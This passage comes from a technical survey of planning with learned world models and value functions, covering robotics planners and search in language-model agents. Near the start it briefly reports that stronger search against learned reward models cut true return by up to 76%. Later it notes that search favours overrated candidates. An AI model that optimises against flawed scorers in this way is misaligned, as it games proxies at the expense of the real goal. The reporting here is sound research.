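A lower temperature $\lambda$ makes the weighted average favour the best samples more strongly. In the steering example, $\lambda = 1$ gives an average of 1.75. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the average is almost exactly 2, the best single sample, and with $\lambda = 10$ it is 1.13, close to the plain average of 1.

A low temperature has a drawback when samples are scarce. *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (2026) tests the method on a simulated four-link arm that has to pass through a narrow gap. With unlimited samples, lowering the temperature brings the plan closer to the best one. With limited samples, it generally increases the sampling error, because the average then depends on only a few of them. A sharper search also needs reliable scores. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found that harder MPPI search against rewards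 learned from human labels cut the true return by up to 76%.

Gradient planning needs a world model and a score that are both differentiable, as neural networks are. The planner calculates how the score would change if each action changed slightly, then moves all the actions a small step in the direction that improves the score. It repeats this dozens of times, usually from many random starting sequences, because each run can only follow the local slope. CEM and MPPI use only each candidate's score, while gradient planning also relies on the slope of the score between candidates, which the training data may constrain poorly.

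### Why a short plan needs a value at its end

A planner that adds up rewards over a few steps ignores everything after those steps. With a planning horizon of two steps, Bista's drone would count the rewards for staying over the crowd and none for flying to the charger, so it would stay until its battery died. Looking eight steps ahead would solve the problem, but the world model would have to make eight predictions in a row, any of which could be wrong, and the planner would have to choose four times as many actions.

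Alternatively, an evaluator can estimate the rewards still to come at the end of the short plan. With a discount factor of 0.9, an accurate evaluator gives the drone at the charger a value of 23.4 and the drone with a dead battery 0, so the same two-step search now chooses the charger.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, built an agent for continuous control around this idea. It scores a candidate sequence of $H$ steps by

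$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

where $z$ is a hidden state, as in MuZero, $R$ is a learned reward predictor and $Q$ is a learned action value. Two more networks encode the observation and predict the next hidden state. The fifth is a policy prior, which proposes actions. In training, the predicted hidden state must match the encoding of the state that actually came next, and the reward and value predictions must match their targets.

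At each step, the planner runs MPPI in this hidden space. It draws some candidate action sequences from the policy prior and the rest from normal distributions centred on the previous plan, shifted forward by one step. The agent executes the first action, then replans. Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks with one set of hyperparameters, and it outperformed earlier methods in all four task families. They also trained agents of different sizes, each on 80 tasks, and the average score rose from 16.0 with a million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents of its kind, but lists robustness and reliable deployment as open problems.

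### A value learned for a different policy

TD-MPC2 trains $Q$ by temporal-difference learning, with the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(z', p(z'))$$

The next action in this formula, $p(z')$, comes from the policy prior, so $Q$ estimates the value of following the prior. But the planner controls the agent and collects the training data. AlphaZero largely avoids this mismatch by training its value estimate on games played with search.

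Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured the consequences. They compared the learned value with the average return over 100 episodes in which the agent followed the prior. On a one-legged hopper with 4 action dimensions, the value was 15% too high. It was 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36 dimensions, and 746% and 2,159% too high on two humanoid tasks with 61. TD-MPC2 already trains five copies of $Q$ and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in its targets, a standard precaution against overestimation. (The percentages describe the error for the prior. The planner's own policy usually earns more, so the overestimate relative to that policy would be smaller.)

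Reinforcement learning usually corrects overestimates, because the agent visits the overrated state and gets less reward than it expected. Lin and colleagues show how planning can prevent this, using a six-state example in which the agent overrates one of two end states. When the agent starts on the left, one step of lookahead leads it to the better end state, which gives a reward of 10, so it never visits the overrated one and the error remains. When it starts on the right, the lookahead is too short to reveal the error, and the agent goes to the wrong end state. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have visited the overrated state early and corrected the error. The second loss in Hamrick and colleagues' SAVE corrects errors of this kind.

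In a large task, the errors spread because the prior learns to choose actions that $Q$ overrates, the targets for $Q$ then use those actions, and the planner's data contain few examples that would correct them. Lin and colleagues instead trained the prior to maximise $Q$ while staying close to the actions the planner took. The learned value then describes a policy much closer to the one that controls the agent. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and reduced the overestimation on all four tasks. It more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return on a set of humanoid locomotion tasks, but the average gain on seven easier benchmark tasks was slight. A version whose prior only imitated the planner did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it, which suggests that keeping $Q$ near the data matters more than how the prior improves on them.

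*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) trains an agent from a fixed set of recordings. It first learns an action value from the recorded actions only. It then fits a state value to those action values, with a penalty that weights underestimates by 0.7 and overestimates by 0.3. The state value therefore approximates the value of the better actions in the recordings, without evaluating actions that the recordings don't cover.

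### LeCun's architecture

In February 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture for autonomous machines that also combines a world model with a learned estimate of outcomes after the plan ends. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists six modules. A perception module estimates the current state, a world model predicts future states, a cost module scores them, and an actor proposes action sequences. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

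The cost module has two parts. Its *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or a breach of a built-in rule. Its *critic* is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. In reinforcement learning terms, the intrinsic cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and the critic is a value function for it. If a courier robot starts down a staircase, the intrinsic cost stays low until the robot falls, while a good critic predicts a high cost at the top step.

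The agent can act in two modes. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* describes Mode 1 as fast and reflexive, linking perception directly to action. In Mode 2, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module scores them. The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the total cost and sends the first action to the motors. Every module is differentiable, so the actor can do this by gradient-based planning. Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that this is close to classical model predictive control, except that the machine learns its world model. They contrast it with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent must act in the real world to learn an action's cost.

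Researchers have built more of the world model than of the other components. LeCun proposed a hierarchy of joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which predict an encoding of the future instead of its pixels. In *H-JEPA* (2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, trained such hierarchies end to end with up to four levels. Each level predicts in steps twice as long as those of the level below. The top level plans towards the goal by gradient descent, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the next level down. This repeats until the bottom level produces motor commands.

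In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze it saw from above. The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost most detail about its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. Success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, with less computation. Planning at several levels and giving each level its own encoding both contributed. In the three-level model, scoring a single-level plan with the more abstract encodings gave only about 21% to 22% success, while a hierarchy with one shared encoding reached little more than half of H-JEPA's success. A third level lowered performance on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, probably because the task's short recordings left too little training data. Zhang and colleagues tested planning on video from real robots only against recordings, without using it to control a robot.

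H-JEPA has neither an intrinsic cost nor a critic. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the top-level planner minimises the squared distance between its encoding and that of the last predicted state. This distance measures how close the plan ends to the goal, but doesn't penalise damage along the way. In 2022 Meta AI left open how to train the critic and how to build the configurator. Other groups have built the critic. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, for example, adds learned reward and value networks to a JEPA. The nearest thing to a configurator in these systems is TD-MPC2's task embedding, a learned list of numbers that adapts all five of its networks to the task. Mode 1 policies are the easiest part to find, since TD-MPC2's prior and most robot controllers are Mode 1 policies.

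### Comparing plans and optimizing them

Gradient planning asks more of a world model than picking the best of several plans does. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, separate the two demands by writing the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its true cost minus an error $\epsilon$, which they call optimism:

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a)$$

If the model underestimates the cost of every candidate by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly by true cost. But if the underestimate varies, a gradient planner, which follows the slope of $C_{\text{pred}}$, moves partly towards lower true cost and partly towards larger underestimates.

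Even a small error can have a steep slope. Suppose the true cost of an action is $a^2$ and the model's optimism is $0.1\sin(50a)$, which never exceeds 0.1. The model still ranks $a = 1$ ahead of $a = 2$, because their true costs are 1 and 4. But the true cost has a slope of 2 at $a = 1$, while the slope of the error ranges from $-5$ to $5$. A gradient search that starts near 1 will therefore get stuck in a nearby local minimum created by the error instead of reaching the true minimum at 0.

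Liu and colleagues tested whether this happens with a trained three-level H-JEPA on the maze task, keeping the world model's weights fixed. They ran the gradient planner from each of 720 saved states. The error of the executed plans, measured as distance from the target in the model's encoding, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 after 10 steps of optimization, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Most of the later computation improved only the predicted error, which kept falling throughout, and the gap between predicted and executed error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

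Eight plans of each of three kinds were then executed from each of 300 saved states. The optimized plans were the best ones found in each of eight separate gradient searches. The recorded plans came from training runs that had passed through similar states. The proposed plans came from a network trained to suggest actions that lead towards a given goal.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation, predicted and executed error | How often the model picked the best of eight | Executed error of its pick | Average optimism |
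|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposed | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model ranked the optimized plans no better than chance. It ranked recorded plans fairly well. Selection may explain part of the difference, because the same score had already been used to choose each optimized plan, leaving less difference among them for it to detect. But selection alone wouldn't explain why the model's estimates were nine times as optimistic for these plans as for the recorded ones.

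Ranking the plans well was also not enough to get a good one. The recorded plans had the highest rank correlation but the worst outcome, because they started in the right place but did not head for the current goal. The proposed plans were slightly harder to rank but led to the best choice.

Liu and colleagues built on these results with a planner that works in three stages at each level of the hierarchy. First, a network proposes a set of plans, turning a different sample of random noise into each plan in four steps. They trained this network on stretches of recorded behaviour, treating the state that each stretch happened to reach as its goal. The second stage, which is optional, improves every plan with a few gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original proposal. Finally, the world model predicts the result of every plan, and the planner picks the one that ends nearest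 the target.

Across three separately trained world models, H-JEPA's own planner solved 67.6% of the maze tasks, using 131 trillion operations per episode. A single proposal solved 44.7%. Comparing multiple proposals solved 78.7% with 1.62 trillion operations, and adding five gradient steps raised this to 89.1% with 5.11 trillion. In a test on one of the models, two gradient steps raised success from 84.0% to 94.7%, but twenty steps gave only 90.7%. On Push-T with a two-level model, the full method raised success from 43.3% to 57.3%. In two other environments, one with four rooms and one with a robot arm that moves a cube, a single proposal already solved every task, so comparing proposals could not raise the success rate.

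CriticJEPA generates proposals with a new learned component and evaluates them using the world model and a distance to the goal. Despite its name, it has no critic in LeCun's sense, because no part of it learns to predict future cost.

### Search error and model error

A planning agent can fail because of its world model, its scoring rule or its search. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) divide failures into *search errors*, which another planner could avoid with the same world model, scoring rule and computing budget, and *model errors*, which no such planner could avoid. Nobody can try every planner, but if an improved planner reduces total failures under the same conditions, the reduction is a lower bound on the number of search errors.

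The world models Yin and colleagues studied take actions in blocks of five. In the training data, neighbouring actions are nearly alike, with a correlation of 0.87 on Push-T, so a block usually pushes in one direction. Standard CEM draws the five actions independently, so they partly cancel. The average of five independent draws with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, against 0.89 for the blocks in the data. Standard CEM therefore seldom samples the strong, steady pushes that solve the task. Their improved planner fixes this mismatch by drawing one action per block and repeating it five times.

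Both planners ran with three published world models on three tasks, for 1,188 episodes each. Failures fell from 135 to 61 with the better search, so at least 55% of the original failures were search errors, or at least 38% after allowing for chance. The lower bound was 74% on the two navigation tasks and 34% on Push-T. On one navigation task, replacing an older world model with a newer one removed 2 of 13 failures, while keeping the older model and using the better search removed 11. Researchers who rank world models by planning success may therefore be ranking how well each one suits a particular search.

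This result and CriticJEPA's both support searching among plans that the world model can evaluate, even though more search only inflated the predictions in CriticJEPA. CriticJEPA's proposals imitate recorded behaviour, and the repeated actions also resemble the training data. Yin and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they repeated actions inside a different planner that executes a single sample instead of an average. On Push-T, 35.4% of that planner's five-step movements then fell outside the training range, compared with 0.7% under CEM, and success dropped.

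In September 2026, Zhang and Li had examined how much of a planner's success is due to its score. They used two of the same world models and executed every candidate in the planner's final round, not only the chosen plan. With a small search of 320 sequences on a ball-in-a-maze task, one model's final candidates included a successful plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the best-scoring plan succeeded in only 56.2%. Much of the success not due to the score came from larger searches and replanning. On Push-T, enlarging the search to 9,000 sequences raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. In the maze, replanning after every few steps raised the success rate from 77.1% to 91.0% with the large search.

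After the large search, the best-scoring plan in the maze succeeded 75.7% of the time and a randomly chosen finalist 76.9%. The score still helped by steering the search towards better finalists. On Push-T, a random finalist succeeded 1.8% of the time after the small search and 66.7% after the large one. Using the score to make the final choice adds little because the surviving plans differ in ways it can't distinguish. Zhang and Li also trained two new scorers that ranked fixed sets of plans better, but neither raised the success rate. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) is more encouraging for work on ranking. Its planning improvements were more closely related to a measure of how well the model ranks decisions than to the model's prediction error.

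### Wrong prediction or wrong judgement

Model error, as Yin and colleagues define it, still combines errors in the world model with errors in the rule that scores its predictions. Zhang and Li separated the two by executing the finalist plans, encoding the states they actually reached, and ranking the plans by the usual distance to the goal. This removes prediction from the ranking, so any remaining error comes from the scoring rule. On a scale where 0 means always picking the best plan and 1 means picking at random, the score in the maze improved from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all the ranking error there came from wrong predictions. On Push-T, the score improved only from 0.58 to 0.53. Even a perfect world model would have left the planner choosing badly on that task, because distance in the encoding is a poor measure of how close the block is to its target.

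Developers should keep prediction and evaluation separate enough to trace a bad decision to one or the other, Li Chen of the robotics research group OpenDriveLab argued at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, according to Chen Shuyu (2026) in *AI到底是「想错了」还是「判错了」？* ("Did the AI imagine it wrong or judge it wrong?"). One example was a driving model trained almost entirely on careful driving. Given a dangerous steering command, such a model may still predict a safe-looking road, and no evaluator can then penalise the command. Li Chen's group added crashes and other mistakes from a simulator to the training data.

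The robot experiments in the talk come from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*. Their system has a video model, which predicts what the robot's cameras will see after a short run of actions, and a separate value model, which scores how far the task has progressed. The score for a run of $H$ actions is the average value of the predicted images minus the value of the current one:

$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat{o}_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

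If the current image has a value of 0.40 and the predicted images average 0.46, the actions get a score of +0.06. The robot's policy learns from these scores. Yang and colleagues use the two models only in training, so the trained robot acts in one pass, without planning. They also limit each imagined episode to two runs of actions, because errors in the predicted video accumulate.

The value model learns from two signals. The first is how far through a successful recording each image comes, which gives a smooth score but can miss small failures, such as a slightly bad grip. The second is temporal-difference learning on successful and failed attempts, which makes the score sensitive to such mistakes. On real robots, the trained policy sorted bricks from a moving conveyor in 85% of trials, compared with 35% for the policy it started from and 50% for the best competing method. It packed a backpack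 in 85% of trials (compared with 30% and 50%) and closed a box in 95% (compared with 35% and 60%).

Yang and colleagues also weakened each model in turn on the brick task, starting from a version of the system that completed it 70% of the time. Completion fell to 15% when the video model had no pretraining on other robot data, and to 35% when the value model was trained without temporal-difference learning. In both cases the robot still picked up and placed bricks more than 97% of the time and failed mostly by sorting them wrongly. A developer who watched only the robot could not have told which model was at fault, which supports the case for testing them separately. The experiments did not test how reliably developers can trace individual failures this way.

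*DexWAC* (2026), a system for robot hands, uses its world model only during training, to generate imagined experience for the critic. When the robot acts, its policy proposes several short sequences of actions and the critic picks one, without predicting what any of them would lead to.

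## Value models and search in language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. One action may be a line of a mathematical argument, a command for a terminal, a search query or a click on a web page. The state consists of the task, everything the model has written so far, and everything the computer or website has returned. The reward usually arrives once, at the end, and is 1 if the answer is right or the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. With no discounting, the value of unfinished work is then the probability that it will succeed, as for the courier robot.

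A language-model agent has too many possible actions to list, so the planner samples a few candidate next steps from the language model. A second model, or an extra output of the same one, scores them, and the planner keeps the best and samples further steps from there. In mathematics the world model is trivial, because writing a line simply adds it to the existing text. Terminal commands are harder to plan with, because the agent usually has to run a command to find out what it does.

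### Scoring finished and unfinished work

The simplest way to use an evaluator is to score finished solutions. In *best-of-N* selection, the model writes N complete solutions and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. Two related methods use voting. Self-consistency returns the most common final answer, and weighted voting adds up the evaluator's scores for each answer and returns the one with the highest total. Suppose five solutions end in 6, 6, 8, 8 and 8, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Self-consistency returns 8. Best-of-N returns 6, and so does weighted voting, because the scores for 6 total 1.6 and those for 8 total 0.9.

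None of these methods changes what the model writes, so they all fail if every solution is wrong. To guide the model as it writes, an evaluator has to score partial solutions. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the two usual kinds of evaluator. An *outcome value model* (OVM) is a value function that estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. It is trained on complete solutions that the language model itself wrote, 50 or 100 per problem, each labelled only by whether its final answer was correct. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a step-by-step verifier that estimates whether the latest step is correct, and it learns from labels on individual steps.

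A correct step can still be useless if it only restates the problem, so Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, multiply each step's correctness score by a score for its prospects. For example, a restatement with scores of 0.95 for correctness and 0.2 for prospects would get 0.19, while a riskier step that introduces a useful equation, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, would get 0.48.

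### Beam search on a small problem

Yu and colleagues used *step-level beam search*, which extends several partial solutions at once. At each step, the planner keeps the $b$ highest-scoring of $K$ candidates, and the language model generates $K/b$ continuations of each, which makes $K$ candidates again. The search stops when all $b$ solutions are complete.

Suppose the problem is: "Pens come in packs of three for £2. What do 12 pens cost after a 25% discount?" The answer is £6. With $K = 4$ and $b = 2$, the language model proposes four first steps and an OVM scores them.

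| First step | Can it lead to £6? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pens are 4 packs | Yes | 0.8 |
| One pen costs about £0.67 | No, because of the rounding | 0.6 |
| After the discount, a pack costs £1.50 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 12 pens cost 12 × £2 = £24 | No | 0.2 |

The planner keeps the first two and gets two continuations of each. "4 packs" leads to "4 packs cost £8", which scores 0.9, and "4 packs cost £12", which scores 0.1. The price per pen leads to "12 pens cost £8.04", which scores 0.6, and "12 pens cost £2.68", which scores 0.1. The planner keeps the £8 and £8.04 continuations. After one more round it has two finished solutions, with answers of £6 and £6.03, and best-of-N picks £6 if the evaluator scores it higher.

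This search generated twelve steps to produce two three-step solutions, while sampling two solutions independently would have taken six. It also discarded a valid route, the one that applied the discount first. That did no harm because another valid route survived. But if the evaluator had scored both valid steps below the two bad ones, the search would have kept only routes that led to wrong answers. Beam search never returns to a discarded route, so accurate scores at later steps could not have fixed the mistake.

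### When wider search loses to plain sampling

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently, without pruning. They tested two language models with 7 billion parameters each, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). Both methods produced between 1 and 32 complete solutions per problem. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one solution was right.

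When each method generated a single solution, search was clearly better. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search started more than 20 percentage points ahead of sampling, but its lead was gone by 16 solutions, and it was about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, sampling overtook OVM-guided search at only 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The next table gives search's lead over sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. Level 5 problems are the hardest, and the last column gives results when the training data contained none of them.

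| Evaluator and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVM, 1 solution | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| OVM, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM, 1 solution | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The comparison was generous to search, since the planner generated eight candidates for every step it kept. Sampling won at 32 solutions with roughly an eighth of the writing. Search also lost most ground on hard problems, where it ought to be most useful. (The PRM's results may be worse partly because its training data were noisy and some step labels were missing.)

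To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the problems that OVM-guided search failed to solve with $K = 64$ and $b = 8$. They called a partial solution valid if the language model could complete it correctly in at least one of several attempts, 4 on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems, the language model had produced valid candidates but the evaluator had discarded all of them. In the other failures, the language model produced no valid candidates at some step. The definition probably inflates the 77% to 89% figure, because it counts a partial solution that succeeds once in 16 attempts as valid even though a good evaluator would rank it low.

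When the planner relied less on the scores, choosing candidates at random but favoring higher-scoring ones, it kept a valid candidate more often in every setting, by up to 11.8 percentage points. Another change was to complete each partial solution once and score the full text, like one of AlphaGo's rollouts. Unlike in AlphaGo, this score worked better alone than in any mixture with the partial solution's score. The same evaluator produced both scores, so it was evidently better at judging complete solutions than partial ones.

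Coverage also overstates how useful repeated sampling is to someone who wants one answer. It counts a problem as solved if any of 32 solutions is right, but that person still has to find the right one. Coverage is the appropriate measure when a perfect checker exists, as in formal proof. For other tasks, the accuracy of the chosen answer matters more. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported this accuracy and the average number of tokens (word fragments) each method generated, using language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

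| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | MATH accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 65.7% | 80 | 30.2% | 250 |
| Best-of-N | 81.9% | 830 | 35.2% | 2,440 |
| Weighted voting | 81.7% | 830 | 37.2% | 2,440 |
| Beam search | 82.8% | 1,550 | 37.8% | 6,500 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% | 10,700 | 37.4% | 59,000 |

By this measure, search kept up with the other methods but gained very little for the extra computation it used. Most of the improvement over a single solution came from having an evaluator choose among finished solutions. The MATH test has only 500 problems, so the gaps between the last three methods there could easily be due to chance.

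Some of the computation was duplicated because the trees held separate branches for "3+4=7" and "4+3=7". Merging branches with the same meaning cut Monte Carlo tree search on GSM8K from 10,700 tokens to about 3,000 without lowering its accuracy. The evaluator also gave very different scores to solutions that were all correct. Wang and colleagues trained it partly on its own later estimates, as in temporal-difference learning, and averaged several evaluators. Together, these two changes to the evaluator raised the tree search's accuracy by about 2 points on each set of problems.

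Looking at more candidates can make a search worse, because picking the top score favours overrated candidates, as in minimax, and this bias grows with the number of candidates. (A later section covers the general problem.) In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derived a maximum useful beam width from this effect and tested it on 5,975 questions in ten domains. When the score was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the language model that wrote it, the best width was 1, so search did not help. When a PRM provided the scores, the maximum useful width was the largest they tested. How far to widen a search therefore depends on the ratio of signal to noise in the scores.

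Fadeeva and colleagues' planner accepts a proposed step with a probability that depends on its combined score, rather than picking the highest-scoring step. It tries up to five proposals before it has to accept one. It repeats the process to produce several independent solutions, then chooses an answer by a vote among them. On five sets of mathematics, science, commonsense and logic problems, this method had higher average accuracy than beam search, weighted voting and other baselines.

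All this evidence comes from small models. Yu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models in early 2025 and did not test larger evaluators or more training data, which they acknowledge might reduce the failures. In follow-up work in 2026, Dalal and colleagues again used 7-billion-parameter models, and Fadeeva and colleagues used language models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The bias should affect any imperfect evaluator, but sampling could overtake search at a quite different point with a strong one.

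### Separate scores for plans and documents

An agent that answers questions by looking things up must decide what to find out next and which of the retrieved documents to rely on. *DecoupleSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate value model for each decision. The first is called planning and the second search, so "planning" here means only choosing what to look for.

In one example, the question is who Gulcicek Hatun's father-in-law was. The language model proposes looking up her husband or her lineage, and the first value model scores the husband option higher. The language model then writes several queries, the retrieval system fetches documents for each, and the second value model gives the highest score to the result that names Murad I. A second round finds Murad's father, Orhan Ghazi. In the standard setting, the agent considers three plans and three sets of search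 results at each step and keeps one plan and one set of results.

The training scores came from tree search. A language model graded each plan and each search result between −1 and 1, and the system averaged these grades with the outcomes of the branches below them, which lowered the scores of steps that led to wrong answers. The two value models produce separate scores, but they share most of their network because both are small extra outputs on the network that writes the plans and queries.

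With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full system answered an average of 39.9% of questions exactly right across five question sets, compared with 35.9% for the same agent when it considered one option at a time. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44.6% and 40.4%.

Sun and colleagues then replaced each value model's ranking with a random choice. Accuracy fell in both cases, and fell further when the random choice was among search results. They explain that search results are easier to judge than plans, because an evaluator can often see whether a document contains the answer to a query but can tell little from a plan about how it will turn out.

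Considering several plans may be at least as useful as considering several sets of search results. Restricting the agent to one plan lowered its accuracy on the HotpotQA question set from 38.6% to 35.4%, while restricting it to one set of search results lowered it only to 36.8%. A poor plan limits what any query can find. Considering five plans gave 35.3%, no better than one, but considering five sets of search results gave 40.2%, the highest accuracy. These effects of widening each choice fit the results on beam search. The tests used 500 questions, so single differences of two or three points are weak evidence, though accuracy also fell with five plans on the other two question sets.

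### Agents that cannot take an action back

Tree search requires returning to earlier states, which is easy in a mathematical argument. An agent that has deleted a file or submitted a web form would need a saved copy of the whole environment to do this, and making one is often impractical, especially on a user's own machine.

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, studied a method in which one language model, the generator, proposes $N$ commands at each turn. A second model, the selector, reads them all and picks one. The agent runs only that command, so it never has to return to an earlier state to try another. The selector is instructed to choose the command most likely to make real progress, and it has no special training as a value model.

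The method looks no further than the next action, so its justification is the one-step improvement described at the start. If $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the generator's chance of success after action $a$ and $V^\pi(s)$ is its average chance before choosing, the difference is the *advantage* of the action:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Bhandari and colleagues prove that the combined agent does at least as well as the generator alone if the advantage of the selected actions averages zero or more over the states the combined agent visits. The selector can therefore make bad choices in some states as long as better choices in others make up for them.

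The method was tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 long tasks carried out in a terminal. Qwen3.6, a generator with 35 billion parameters, solved 47.5% of tasks alone, 52.8% with four candidates per turn and 55.2% with eight. K2-Horizon, a generator with 375 billion parameters, solved 73.3% alone, 77.9% with four candidates and 76.7% with eight. Using two candidates made almost no difference. The agents needed 40% to 50% fewer turns but generated 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens in total.

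The selectors tended to choose commands that edited files or ran tests over commands that only read something, and they rejected repeats of commands that had already failed. For K2-Horizon, this mainly prevented attempts from running out of context or ending in an error. For Qwen3.6, it mainly reduced wrong submissions.

These results extend the idea to far stronger models than those of Yu and colleagues, but they don't include a similar comparison with repeated sampling. Both selectors were stronger than the generators they guided. In public tests with different agent software, each solved more than 80% of the tasks by itself, more than any of the combined agents did. One of them, Kimi-K3, generated 67,000 tokens per attempt to choose among K2-Horizon's four candidates, nearly as many as K2-Horizon needed for a whole attempt alone. Anyone with access to such a selector might do better to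 use it for the whole task. Bhandari and colleagues did not test a selector weaker than the generator, and they describe the method as closer to a thought experiment than a practical approach.

A small value model can also choose between candidates. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent for finding and combining information, in which a 4-billion-parameter value model picks the better of two candidates at every step. The agent repeats this process several times, and the same value model chooses among the final answers or weights them in a vote. With more computation, the agent makes more attempts but still compares only two candidates per step. This seems sensible given how evaluators fail in wider searches.

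Most language-model agents still appear not to use explicit search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, names the amount of computation required and the quality of the scores as the two main obstacles, and lists making tree search a general-purpose reasoning method as a goal for future work. Even in proof-finding, where a failed step can be undone without harm, some newer systems simply give a general-purpose model access to Lean. More commonly, one model writes a long chain of reasoning, in which it may try several routes and abandon some without an outside program managing the search.

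### Critics that work only in training

An evaluator may still shape the behaviour of an agent that acts without search. The systems above use an evaluator when they make decisions, so its errors directly change what the agent does. In reinforcement learning, a value model called a critic can instead help train the policy and then go unused when the agent acts, as in the RISE robots.

The critic helps assign credit for the result to individual actions. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method, it does this through the temporal-difference error, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which measures how much each action changed the expected outcome.

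Suppose a coding agent starts a task with a value of 0.25. It runs a test that reveals the bug, and the value rises to 0.6. It then edits the wrong file, and the value drops to 0.3. Finally it corrects the edit and succeeds, for a reward of 1. Without discounting, the three changes are +0.35, −0.3 and +0.7. The advantage that PPO uses for training adds later changes to each action's own, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step:

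$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, training would discourage the wrong edit, but with $\lambda = 1$ the edit gets an advantage of +0.4 because the attempt eventually succeeded. A lower $\lambda$ gives more weight to the critic's value estimates for intermediate steps and less to the final result.

A critic is typically another network as large as the policy, which roughly doubles the memory needed, and it can be unstable to train. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, trains the policy without a critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of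 +0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. GRPO then rescales these advantages by the spread of the group's rewards. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so in the coding example the wrong edit would get as much credit as the test that found the bug.

GRPO became the usual choice for training models to reason, but it is less practical for long agent tasks. Some attempts take far longer than others, and a group can't be used until its slowest attempt finishes. By then the policy has changed, so the faster attempts come from an outdated version. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) went back to a critic so that training could use one attempt per task, as soon as it ended. The method, SAO, was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. DeepLearning.AI's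 *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* adds that Z.ai switched because it had divided the long attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average as a group.

Hou and colleagues made several changes to get a good enough critic. They first trained it on a large amount of data, then updated it twice for every policy update. They froze its attention layers, where training had been unstable. They skipped text returned by the environment when calculating changes in value, since the policy had not written it.

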